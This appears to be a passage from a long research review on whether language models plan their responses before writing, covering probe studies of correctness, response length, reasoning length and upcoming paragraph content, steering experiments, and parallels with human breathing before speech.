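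That comparison favours the probe, which learned from many labelled responses by the same model, while the chat models had no such training. People would probably also do badly if they had to say how many syllables their next answer would contain. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, which may change the answer. A model could correctly estimate the answer it is about to give and still score poorly, because the researchers compared the estimate with an answer to a different prompt.

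A model's stated estimate can also be better than a probe's. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked six models how likely they were to answer a question correctly. Most of these estimates were worse than a probe's, but on simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.913, against 0.835 for the probe.

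### From predictable to planned

In three of the six tasks, the predicted property appears after very little text. One story begins with a big car named Dependable, and the model continues, "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". The animal is the tenth word of the continuation. For multiple-choice answers and stances on claims, only one short sentence has to come first.

That sentence may also have little effect on the answer. In one question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. A model can pick "populated areas" from the question alone. Finding this answer with a probe before the explanation is written shows that the model chose its answer quickly, not that it planned the content of the explanation.

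The number of reasoning steps is a longer-range property, but the problem largely determines it. In another problem, Randy has 60 mango trees and five fewer than half as many coconut trees, and the question is how many trees he has in all. The solution takes three steps: halve 60, subtract 5, and add the result to 60. A probe that predicts about three steps may have found a representation of the problem's structure rather than of the coming solution.

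A text-only baseline would help here, but Dong and colleagues report none. They compare results on the four classification tasks with random guessing, and report only correlations for length and steps. A story set on a beach makes some animals more likely than others, so beating a one-in-four guess is a weak test. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task on newer models and also swapped hidden states between stories. They judged planning unlikely in that task.

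One of the researchers' arguments for their interpretation is that the probes work on new datasets, so they can't depend entirely on the quirks of one dataset. This gives the interpretation some support, but the two datasets in each pair are similar. For example, harder maths problems need more steps in both GSM8K and MATH, so a probe that detected only difficulty would transfer too.

Another argument is that small probes suffice, which suggests that the information is easy to find. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe the problem of probes learning relationships of their own, and a small probe has less capacity to do this. But a probe with 4,096 inputs and 16 hidden units still has more than 65,000 weights.

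Finally, predictions improve over the layers, at least for length, steps and content, which the researchers take as evidence of learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. The improvement does suggest that the model computes something that is not available from its first layers, but this could be an understanding of the question, which also takes many layers. These arguments make it more likely that the probes found something real and general in the models, but none of them distinguishes a plan for the response from a representation of the prompt, and the researchers leave open the question of causation.

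### Whether the answer will be correct

Correctness is the oddest of the six properties to call a plan, since a model that picks the wrong nerve injury presumably did not plan to be wrong. A probe that predicts the error must be detecting something else, such as the question's difficulty in general, its difficulty for this particular model, or the model's uncertainty.

The evidence that correctness is predictable is mixed. In a parallel study from the same month, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the state of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt. The probes could often predict whether the model would refuse a request or stick to a required format, such as exactly three bullet points. They could also abstain when their confidence was low. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, they made a prediction for 83% of prompts, and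 over 90% of these predictions were right. But they did little better than chance at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be incorrect. Ashok and May suspect that a probe can't detect errors that the model itself can't recognise.

Several later studies did predict correctness, and they also measured how far the text of the question would get you. Afzal and colleagues compared their probes with BERT, a small language model that they trained to classify the text of the prompt. Half of the answers in each test set were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Before the first token of the solution, the results were as follows:

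| Problems | Model that solved them | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Competition | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| School exams | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Algebra | Mistral-7B | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Competition | Mistral-7B | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| School exams | Mistral-7B | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe did better than the text alone in all six cases, but in five of them the text alone gave more than two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing. The smallest lead, 1.6 points on about 1,000 problems, could easily be due to chance.

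It also matters which features of the text a study controls for. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on a model's hidden states to predict whether its first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The AUC was still 0.842 after Di Cicco removed everything in the hidden states that varied linearly with prompt length, so the probe did not just measure length. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and their wording may reveal their difficulty. The study has no baseline that uses the words to test this.

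### Difficulty in general, or for this model?

If a probe only measured how hard a question is for everyone, it should give similar readings across models. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), the readings from four models ranked problems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.926. Surface features of the problems explained about half of the variance in these readings, and shifting one model's hidden state along the probe's direction did not change the length of its reasoning.

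Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated the two kinds of difficulty. They used about 4,000 problems from American school maths competitions, where real students' results show how hard each problem is for humans. They also had each model attempt every problem several times, and trained one probe to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate. The human-difficulty probe was much more accurate, with Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, against 0.40 to 0.64 for the success-rate probe. A baseline using weighted word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate.

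So it is easier to predict from hidden states what students find hard than what the model will get wrong. But in tests with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the second probe's predictions identified the model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. The probe therefore seems to pick up some information that is specific to the model.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the subject of the questions. They trained probes on trivia and compared them with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of each question from a separate text model. On further trivia questions, the text-only classifier won for five of the six models. On other subjects, the probes usually did better. For Mistral 7B, the results were:

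| Test questions | Probe (AUC) | Text only (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.796 | 0.846 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 | 0.493 |
| Maths word problems | 0.579 | 0.559 |

The text-only classifier had apparently learned which kinds of trivia the model gets wrong, which is of little use for arithmetic. The probe had picked up a more general signal, though it failed on maths word problems.

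The probe's most extreme scores suggest that it may be measuring how familiar the model is with the subject of the question. When Mistral 7B had to give people's birth years, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while one of the lowest-scoring wrong answers was for a wrestler called Yokozuna. Scores were also very low when models answered "I don't know". Familiarity depends on what the model has learned, so the probe would be detecting more than the prompt's wording, but a model can be familiar with Einstein without having prepared a sentence about him.

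The benefit of using hidden states also varies between models. The gain of at most about 3 points in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* was for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, hidden states added 21 to 25 points over the best text-based predictor on two sets of trivia questions, and the probe kept about 81% of its lead over guessing when applied to a different dataset. The gain may be larger for Llama because the developers of Llama 3 trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. A representation of which questions the model can answer correctly would be useful for determining when to refuse. If the model uses such a representation, it would help determine whether the model answers rather than what it says.

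### What the prompt leaves open

Predictions of success get worse when models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems with low, medium and high reasoning effort. As effort increased, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The remaining failures may be harder to predict because they are rarer and more unusual. But the AUC would also fall if the outcome depended increasingly on work that the model does after the prompt.

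Sampling limits prediction more strictly. A model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even though both answers start from the same hidden state at the end of the prompt. A probe of that state can therefore at best predict how often the model succeeds.

Researchers can find information about one particular answer only after the model has started writing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, using hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758. Across questions, a predictor that used only the visible text did about as well. But some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, where question difficulty cannot explain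 the difference.

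## Length of a response before its first word

Predicting response length is useful to companies that run language models, because if a server handles requests with short responses first, fewer users have to wait behind a long one. Length also seems a promising place to look for planning, because it is a property of the whole response. Dong and colleagues' probes ranked responses by length quite well, but the study had no text-only baseline like the one Merzouk and colleagues built, so it doesn't show how much of this came from the wording of the prompt.

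### What the wording of the prompt gives away

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. Five consisted of trivia, multiple-choice questions, or maths and reasoning problems, and the other two required only counting up or down, for example from 200 to 0. A linear probe predicted the number of tokens in the response from the hidden states of all layers at once at the end of the prompt. The researchers compared its predictions with the best possible constant guess, the median length in the test set.

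The probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that they ran. On the five ordinary datasets, its error was 57% to 88% as large. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the school maths problems, they also predicted length from the prompt's surface features:

| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
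| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the prompt-end state | 42.3 |

The probe reduces the error by 16.4 tokens, and surface features of the wording alone reduce it by 8.2, half as much.

Because the researchers sampled the responses, Llama's repeated answers to the same problem varied in length by 30 to 35 tokens, depending on how one calculates the spread. The best possible predictor would therefore improve on the constant guess by only about 24 to 29 tokens. The probe achieves 57% to 69% of that improvement, and the surface features achieve about a third.

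The rest of the probe's advantage over the baseline may still come from how the model represents the problem, since the baseline ignores word order. Researchers could test this by predicting Llama's response lengths from the hidden states of a different model that reads the same prompts. If those predictions were equally accurate, the probe would be relying on information about the problem rather than about Llama's coming response.

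The probe did best at counting down, where its error for Llama was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for the constant guess. This result is the least informative about planning because the prompt gives the starting number, which fixes the length of the response. The probe only has to recover that number. The training and test sets also cover the same 301 prompts.

### Revising the estimate during the response

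Merzouk and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how many tokens remain in a response. The countdown takes the probe's prediction from before the response begins and subtracts the tokens generated since, so a prediction of 200 becomes 150 after 50 tokens. The other method uses a second probe, which makes a fresh prediction from the hidden state at every token. For Llama on GSM8K, the average error over the whole response was 70.2 tokens for a constant guess, 44.0 for the countdown and 36.6 for the second probe. Across the 20 combinations, the second probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, roughly tied in two and did worse in five.

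Hidden states usually gain information about the remaining length as the response unfolds. One would expect this even without a plan, because the text so far also shows how the solution is going. The researchers did not test how well a predictor could estimate the remaining length from that text alone.

Unlike the countdown, the second probe's estimate can rise. Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" before correcting themselves, which usually means more text will follow. Llama never did so on these problems, so the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 solutions. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at this word and fell by an average of 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. In one solution, it rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

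The model may have noticed a mistake and extended its plan, but a probe could also learn that "Wait" tends to come well before the end of a solution, and add 73 tokens whenever the word appears. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't separate these explanations. All 55 cases also came from the half of the solutions on which the probe's predictions were worst.

### Making responses longer or shorter

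Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states at every token while it solved 1,319 problems. Steering at layer 24 changed the average response length from 227 tokens to 155 when pushing towards shorter responses, and to 283 when pushing equally hard towards longer ones. A push 1.5 times as strong towards longer responses raised the average to 741 tokens, but 58% of those responses reached the 1,024-token limit.

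The researchers tried three layers, and chose this layer and the range from 155 to 283 tokens as their main result after seeing all three results. At layer 8, a mild push towards longer responses made them shorter. At layer 16, the same push made 67% of responses reach the limit. The researchers didn't measure whether the steered answers were still correct, and they didn't try random directions, which might also have changed the length.

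They avoid the word "plan" because steering can't show that the model normally uses the estimate. Showing this would require removing or replacing the model's own activity along this direction during ordinary generation.

### Reasoning length in reasoning models

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models set the amount of reasoning in advance, and that the size of a particular vector in the hidden states controls this amount. The models they studied write a long chain of thought between two special markers before answering. Such models tend to reason for longer on harder problems.

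They used five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four were versions of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the fifth was QwQ-32B. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The researchers saved the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, trained a linear probe on 90% of the problems to predict the number of reasoning tokens, and tested it on the rest. Its predictions correlated with the true numbers at above 0.8, and the later layers gave better predictions.

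There was no text-only baseline. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning, so a probe that detected only difficulty could score well here. Testing the probe within a single difficulty level would have been more informative.

#### The direction vectors

To find out how the models represent the coming length, Sheng and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each difficulty level and subtracted the average for level 1:

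rᵢ = (average state at level i) − (average state at level 1)

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 1) at level 1, (3, 2) at level 3 and (5, 3) at level 5. Then r₃ would be (2, 1) and r₅ would be (4, 2), which has the same direction but twice the length. The actual vectors roughly followed this pattern. In the layer where the four vectors were most alike, their cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors were also longer at harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning.

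The near-perfect similarity is less striking than it looks, because all four vectors were computed by subtracting the same average. If level 1 problems differed from the others in some unrelated way, such as their phrasing, all four vectors would share that difference. Comparing each level with the one below it would be a stricter test. A more basic problem is that the vectors were built from differences in difficulty, and length is involved only because it rises with difficulty.

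They next added a multiple of the average vector to the hidden states, at every layer and every token. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the results were as follows:

| Model | Tokens at −0.2 | Tokens unsteered | Tokens at +0.2 | Accuracy at −0.2 | Accuracy unsteered | Accuracy at +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
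| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 17.4% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48.4% | 60.6% | 55.9% |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning in every model, sometimes drastically. Adding it lengthened the reasoning in three of these four models but shortened it in the 14-billion-parameter model. On maths problems, the length of the final answer after the reasoning hardly changed, so the vector doesn't make all text longer. Adding a moderate amount of the vector also raised accuracy slightly. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over three sets of maths problems rose from 66.9% to 68.8%.

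GPQA questions normally have four options, so an accuracy of 5.7% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. A push that strong probably disrupts other things besides the amount of reasoning.

#### How the vector ends the reasoning

Steering seems to work partly by changing how likely the model is to produce the marker that closes the reasoning. Subtracting the vector raised the marker's logit, the score that a model converts into a token's probability, and adding it lowered the logit. The effect was much larger on this marker than on randomly chosen tokens.

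Sheng and colleagues then changed the marker's logit directly, without the vector. Multiplying it by 0.8 made the smallest model reason for about 16,000 tokens and then give almost no answer. They conclude that the change in the logit is a result of planning rather than its cause. But multiplying one score by a fixed number at every step is a crude intervention, and its failure doesn't show that the vector contains a plan. They also report that steering raises the logits of words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", as evidence that its effect is not superficial, but the increase for "Wait" was less than a ten-millionth.

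The experiments show that something related to difficulty can affect how long a model reasons, but not that the model fixes the length in advance. Sheng and colleagues altered the hidden states throughout the response, as did Merzouk and colleagues, so the effect could come entirely from the repeated changes at each step. A test of advance planning would have to change only the states that exist before the reasoning starts, then let the model continue undisturbed.

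### When the prompt asks for a certain length

A model can use information about length when a user asks for, say, 300 words, but models are often bad at meeting such requests. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four models by rewarding responses more the closer they came to the requested length. For instance, a 240-word response to a request for 300 words misses by 20% and earns a reward of 0.8. The models also practised counting the words in their own responses. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from the requested length fell from 31% to 11%.

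Zhang and colleagues then used linear probes to predict the actual length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses from its hidden states at two points. At the first token of the response, the correlation between predicted and actual length was close to zero in shallow layers but rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, it was already high at layer 2. The researchers interpret the first result as planning and the second as awareness of how much the model has written. The trained model had the highest correlations at both points.

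Each of the 100 prompts in this test stated a target length, so a probe could simply read the target from the hidden state. It would then score better on the trained model even if training had not changed that hidden state, because the trained model's responses are closer to their targets. The first result also calls for caution because 100 prompts is a small sample when a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

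Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a model can have information about length without being able to use it to control length. Training models only to count words left their ability to meet length requests almost unchanged. For example, the score of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 46.0 to 46.8 out of 100, and that of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 40.9 to 40.7. Models trained first to count words and then to meet length requests scored about 4 points higher than models trained only on length requests. Counting therefore seems to help once other training teaches a model to use it.

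### How accurate the predictions are now

*OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a length predictor for servers. It builds on speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. This is faster than producing them one by one. The draft model receives hidden states from three layers of the main model and learns to continue the text. OUTLETS adds a small network that predicts response length from the draft model's own states.

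The table shows the average error before the first token, in tokens. ShareGPT contains conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca contains single instructions.

| Predictor | Llama-3.1-8B, ShareGPT | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Qwen3-30B-A3B, ShareGPT | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUTLETS | 80.6 | 46.0 | 186.7 | 172.1 |
| Probe on the main model's hidden states | 84.9 | 46.8 | 210.8 | 189.0 |
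| BERT, using only the text | 132.8 | 102.9 | 262.2 | 200.0 |
| Asking the model | 283.3 | 285.1 | 936.2 | 656.2 |
| *Average length of a response* | *356* | *250* | *1,054* | *726* |

OUTLETS's predictions are off by about 18% to 24% of the average length, which is accurate enough to be useful. In a test on a busy server, using them to spread requests across machines and serve short ones first reduced the 99th-percentile waiting time for short requests from 59.8 to 39.0 seconds. But Wen and colleagues left out responses longer than 2,048 tokens, so these figures don't cover the very long outputs of models that work as agents.

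A probe on Llama's hidden states predicts response length far better than BERT does from the prompt, but for Qwen on Alpaca, the probe beats BERT by only 11 tokens. BERT is also much smaller than Llama or Qwen, so a stronger model given the same prompt might narrow the gap.

When asked to estimate how long their responses will be, the models do very poorly. On Alpaca, Llama's average error was larger than the average response length, so guessing zero every time would have been more accurate.

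OUTLETS usually beats the probe, but the main model may not contain more information about length than the probe finds. Some of the information OUTLETS uses may come from the additional work the draft model does to extend the text, though the source doesn't matter to engineers.

### Breathing before speaking

People's breathing before they speak also gives a measurable sign of what they are about to say. If speakers know roughly how much they will say, they might breathe in more deeply before a long utterance than a short one.

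The best evidence for this comes from reading aloud. Whalen and Kinsella-Shaw (1994), in *Exploring the relationship of breath intake to utterance duration*, had three people say single sentences of 5 to 82 syllables. Before each sentence, the speakers breathed in fully and then out to a set level, so that leftover air from the previous sentence could not distort the results. Breath intake correlated with sentence length at 0.65, 0.50 and 0.29 for the three speakers, which means that length accounted for about 42% of the variation in one speaker's breaths but only 8% in another's.

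The full paper on this work, *Exploring the relationship of inspiration duration to utterance duration* (1997), adds that the number of clauses made no difference to how long people breathed in. According to Kallay, Mayr and Redford in *Characterizing the Coordination of Speech Production and Breathing*, a later German study by Fuchs and colleagues (2013) similarly found that people took longer and deeper breaths before longer sentences, but not before more complex ones. So these breaths seem to reflect the amount of speech rather than its structure.

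People reading a sentence aloud can see how long it is. To remove this cue, Kallay and colleagues had six people memorise 20 unrelated sentences, half of 6 syllables and half of 12, and recite them twelve times. The speakers took a breath after 87% of the long sentences and 64% of the short ones, but they were about equally likely to take one before a long sentence (71%) as before a short one (72%). They seem to have been recovering from what they had just said rather than preparing for what came next.

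The experiment suggests that the visible text contributed to the results from reading, but it doesn't show that people never prepare their breathing. Twelve syllables take less than three seconds to say, so the longer sentences may not have required extra air. Reciting unrelated sentences is also an odd way of speaking, and people doing it may think only about the next few words.

#### Spontaneous speech

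Results are mixed for spontaneous speech, where nobody has fixed the length beforehand. *Characterizing the Speech Breathing Kinematics of Older Adults With Presbyphonia* examined monologues by people with an age-related voice disorder and by a control group. Speakers in both groups tended to start longer utterances with more air in their lungs (a regression coefficient of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.42).

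In *Breathing for answering*, Torreira, Bögels and Levinson (2015) recorded conversations between seven pairs of Dutch friends, using chest bands to measure their breathing, and analysed 171 questions and answers. Speakers breathed in before 53% of the answers, and were more likely to do so before longer ones. But when they did breathe in, neither the depth nor the duration of the breath was related to the length of the answer.

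These breaths most often began about 15 milliseconds after the end of the question. Because the breathing muscles take at least 140 milliseconds to respond, the speakers must often have triggered the breath while the other person was still talking. Torreira and colleagues infer that the speakers had already prepared the length of the answer to some extent. The speakers may have had only a sense of whether the answer would be short or long, since only the presence of a breath was related to length.

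The causation could also run the other way, because someone who happens to have plenty of air can keep talking. Włodarczak and Heldner (2017), in *Respiratory Constraints in Verbal and Non-verbal Communication*, argue that people partly fit what they say to the breath they have. In their recordings of 24 Swedish speakers, short responses like "mhm" often came late in a breath, when little air was left, and nods were most common near its very end. When people spoke at greater length, they breathed out more air than they had just breathed in, which suggests they hadn't measured out the air in advance. Włodarczak and Heldner also note that earlier studies found fairly weak effects that varied between speakers, and some found none.

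### What could length information be for?

Dong and colleagues' probes predicted response length with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for chat models on familiar kinds of prompts, much higher than the 0.29 to 0.65 found in studies of breathing in people reading aloud. These figures don't show that models have more information about length than people do, because a probe learns from thousands of examples how to weigh thousands of numbers to predict length, whereas a breath is a single measurement that also depends on posture, effort and the need for oxygen. A fairer comparison would use a similar predictor trained on recordings of brain activity.

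The two kinds of research also share a weakness. Readers can see how long a written sentence is before they plan anything, and a prompt often indicates how long the response will be. When Kallay and colleagues removed the written text, the relation with the next sentence's length disappeared. In models, the wording of the prompt explained half of the probe's improvement on GSM8K.

The main difference is that speakers have a use for knowing the length of a response in advance. Someone who starts a long sentence with little air will have to stop in the middle or strain to finish. The estimate can be rough, because people can always take another breath. A sense of how many messages they have prepared would be enough, and they would adjust at least their breathing to it before the first word.

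A model doesn't run out of breath, and nobody has shown that any part of it uses an estimate of length in a comparable way. There are several things such an estimate could be for:

- **Choosing the opening.** A one-word response starts with the answer itself, while a long one may start with an introduction or a heading. Information related to length therefore helps to predict the very first token. This would fit the breadcrumbs explanation, in which a model computes something for the current token that also happens to be relevant later.
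- **Stopping.** A model must produce a special token to end its response. But it could do this by checking whether the question has been answered, without having estimated the length beforehand.
- **Meeting a request for a certain length.** Here a model clearly needs some representation of length, but most prompts don't include such a request.
- **Reasoning for long enough.** As Sheng and colleagues' steering results show, models that stop reasoning too early often get the answer wrong. Training that rewards correct answers could therefore favour hidden states that delay the end of the reasoning on hard problems.

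The last of these seems the most likely to be something like a budget. But a state that represents "this problem is hard" would also explain it, if that state made the closing marker less likely until the model had found a solution.

Counting tasks help separate length from difficulty, because counting to 300 is easy but takes many tokens. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes for remaining length on one dataset and tested them on the others. On both counting tasks, probes trained on GSM8K did worse than a constant guess for Llama and Mistral, but slightly better for Olmo. Probes trained on a broader set of reasoning problems beat the constant guess on both tasks for Llama and Olmo, and on one of the two for Mistral. The GSM8K probes may have learned mostly what makes maths solutions long, and the broader ones may have learned something closer to length itself. A more direct test would train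 a probe on ordinary prompts, then check whether its predictions follow length or difficulty on hard problems that ask for a one-word answer and easy questions that ask for 500 words.

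## Topic and order of content: paragraphs in models, discourse in speakers and writers

Two 212-token answers to the question about oceans could share almost no content. One might cover oxygen, then climate, then fishing, while the other covers only coral reefs. To find anything like macroplanning in a model, researchers have to look for the points its answer will cover. In their story task, Dong and colleagues predicted one piece of content, an animal. Later studies tried to recover whole paragraphs.

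### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for the content of upcoming paragraphs in a model's hidden states at the blank lines between paragraphs. They say a model plans at the scale of paragraphs if its hidden states reveal a paragraph's content before the model generates it. This is the weakest of the three senses of planning, which only requires that the information be decodable. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer a plan the model doesn't have, and that a failed attempt to decode a plan might miss a real one.

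They first collected a million writing prompts, each naming a type of text, a title, some topics and a rough length. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, wrote the responses, which came to about ten million paragraphs. The model represents a blank line as a token, so there is a hidden state at each layer for the moment when one paragraph has ended and the next has no words yet. The researchers decoded these states in two ways:

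- The **Continuation ParaScope** copies the states from all layers into a fresh run of the same model, in which the only text is a blank line. The model then continues for up to 128 tokens. This requires no training, and resembles the transplants that Pal and colleagues used for single tokens.
- The **TAE ParaScope** relies on a text autoencoder called SONAR, which compresses a text into 1,024 numbers and can turn such numbers back into text. From 100,000 examples, the researchers trained a linear map that takes information from the last 12 of the model's 28 layers and predicts the SONAR numbers of the coming paragraph. SONAR then converts the prediction into words.

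They scored each decoded paragraph by converting it and the paragraph Llama had written into vectors and measuring their cosine similarity. For comparison, they had the model write from a blank line alone, from a blank line followed by the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph, and from the whole preceding text. They also passed the real paragraph through SONAR and back to see how much the autoencoder itself loses.

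| Source of the text | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank line only | 0.20 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 |
| Real paragraph, passed through SONAR | 0.94 |

So the hidden states at the blank line are roughly as informative about the coming paragraph as five of its tokens. When a different model computed the similarities, the TAE ParaScope still scored higher than five tokens (0.51 against 0.44), but the Continuation ParaScope fell further behind (0.33).

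A language model also graded the decoded paragraphs for subject and detail. The TAE ParaScope's text was in at least a related field (as archaeology is to history) in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for the Continuation ParaScope and 51% for ten revealed tokens. The Continuation ParaScope more often matched the original on details with some supporting facts, doing so in 15% of cases, compared with 3% for the TAE ParaScope and 17% for five revealed tokens.

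In one example, the real paragraph began "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step towards managing your symptoms". The TAE ParaScope produced repetitive advice about understanding "your migraine disorders". The Continuation ParaScope produced fluent advice about understanding the importance of sleep. It recovered the opening word and the kind of paragraph, but not the illness. Another real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The TAE ParaScope produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the Continuation ParaScope produced a template for any conference, with gaps for the year, place and field.

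In the five-token comparison, a model given five tokens after a blank line doesn't have the rest of the document. An article about migraines will probably still be about migraines in its next paragraph. The hidden state at the blank line depends on everything written so far, so it can contain the article's topic without containing any plan for the next paragraph. A stricter test, which Pochinkov and colleagues don't report, would use the previous paragraph to predict the SONAR numbers of the next one. If that also gave a similarity of about 0.55, the TAE ParaScope result would show only that paragraphs in the same article resemble each other.

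The details are harder to explain in this way, since an article's topic doesn't determine the facts in its next paragraph. But both decoders did worst on the details.

### Outlines of whole responses

The same researchers tried to decode an outline of the entire response before the model wrote its first word. A larger Llama model summarised each of Llama-3.2-3B's responses in four or five numbered points. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict the outline's SONAR embedding from the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

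The results were weak. The decoded outline matched the real one's subject at least slightly in 61% of cases, and at least moderately in 54%. Only 24% shared even minimal detail, such as a single concept. For an article on student loans, the decoded outline started with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and then repeated "Increased Expenditure" over and over. For an article on the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about a metre tall, the decoded outline was about "small-scale dinosaurs".

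Even the 61% is weak evidence of planning, because the prompts contained a title and a list of topics. Copying the title would probably have matched the subject more often.

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that such a small model either doesn't plan at this scale or represents the outline in a form that a linear map can't decode, and they lean towards the first explanation. The SONAR autoencoder could also explain the result, because its developers designed it for sentences and one vector may not hold an outline with five points and several subpoints. The researchers compared the decoded outlines with ones that another model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote after reading the full text. Passing the true outlines through SONAR and back, as they did for paragraphs, would have shown how much structure the vector can hold.

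The grading scheme included a score for the order of the points, but the researchers discuss only the results for subject and detail. So few points were recovered that there was little to put in order.

### What changes at the blank line

To find out when information about the next paragraph appears, Pochinkov and colleagues switched to Gemma-2-9B, a larger model that keeps a full stop and a blank line as separate tokens. Llama 3 can merge them into one. They used 20 pairs of unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture, and applied the Continuation ParaScope at each token around the paragraph break.

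The decoded texts had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. The researchers conclude that the model plans only a fairly short way ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph just before writing it.

The model could still have had access to the second topic despite the low figure before the break. In a related experiment, the prompt asked for 50 words about cleaning a house and then 50 words about either monster trucks or a kidney disease. Attention can retrieve the second topic from a prompt like this at any point, so the model doesn't have to carry it in its hidden state during the first topic, just as somebody reading from a list of errands doesn't have to keep the second one in mind while doing the first. The decoder is also biased towards the current topic, since a state from the middle of a sentence mostly helps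 to finish that sentence.

A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers replaced tokens near the break with a blank line and decoded the states there. With the blank line five tokens before the real break, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for unaltered text. So the model could often bring up the next topic early if something indicated that a new paragraph was starting. The effect varied widely between positions and texts, and the researchers say that a blank line causes it in some cases but not generally.

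They also used the house-cleaning prompts to test which layers influence the topic of the second paragraph, by combining the lower layers' states from one version with the upper layers' states from the other. The model had 42 layers, the same number as Gemma-2-9B. Layers 25 to 35 had the most influence on whether the paragraph was about trucks or kidneys. The first 25 had hardly any, and the last few had a smaller effect that probably reflects the choice of the first word. Dong and colleagues similarly found that an animal or an answer can best be read from the upper layers, but the result here rests on a single pair of prompts.

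### How far ahead do the computations reach?

A decoder may fail to find information that is there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on training a model to predict the property of interest. Besides the complaint that probes can learn relationships of their own, they object that a probe's error depends on how complicated its target is. If a probe predicts the tenth token worse than the second, the tenth may just be harder to predict from any source.

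They used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Hidden states contain too many numbers for a direct calculation, so the researchers compressed them first:

1. Take all the hidden states for the text so far, except those in the top layer. These represent the work that the model has done before writing its next token.
2. Take the top-layer state from which the model chooses some later token.
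3. For each of these two kinds of states, train a network to summarise them with a single code from a fixed list, such that a second network can roughly reconstruct the states from the code. Neither network learns to predict the later states from the earlier ones.
4. Run many texts through the model and count how often each early code occurs together with each later code.
5. Calculate the mutual information from these counts, and repeat for tokens further and further ahead.

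The formula is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

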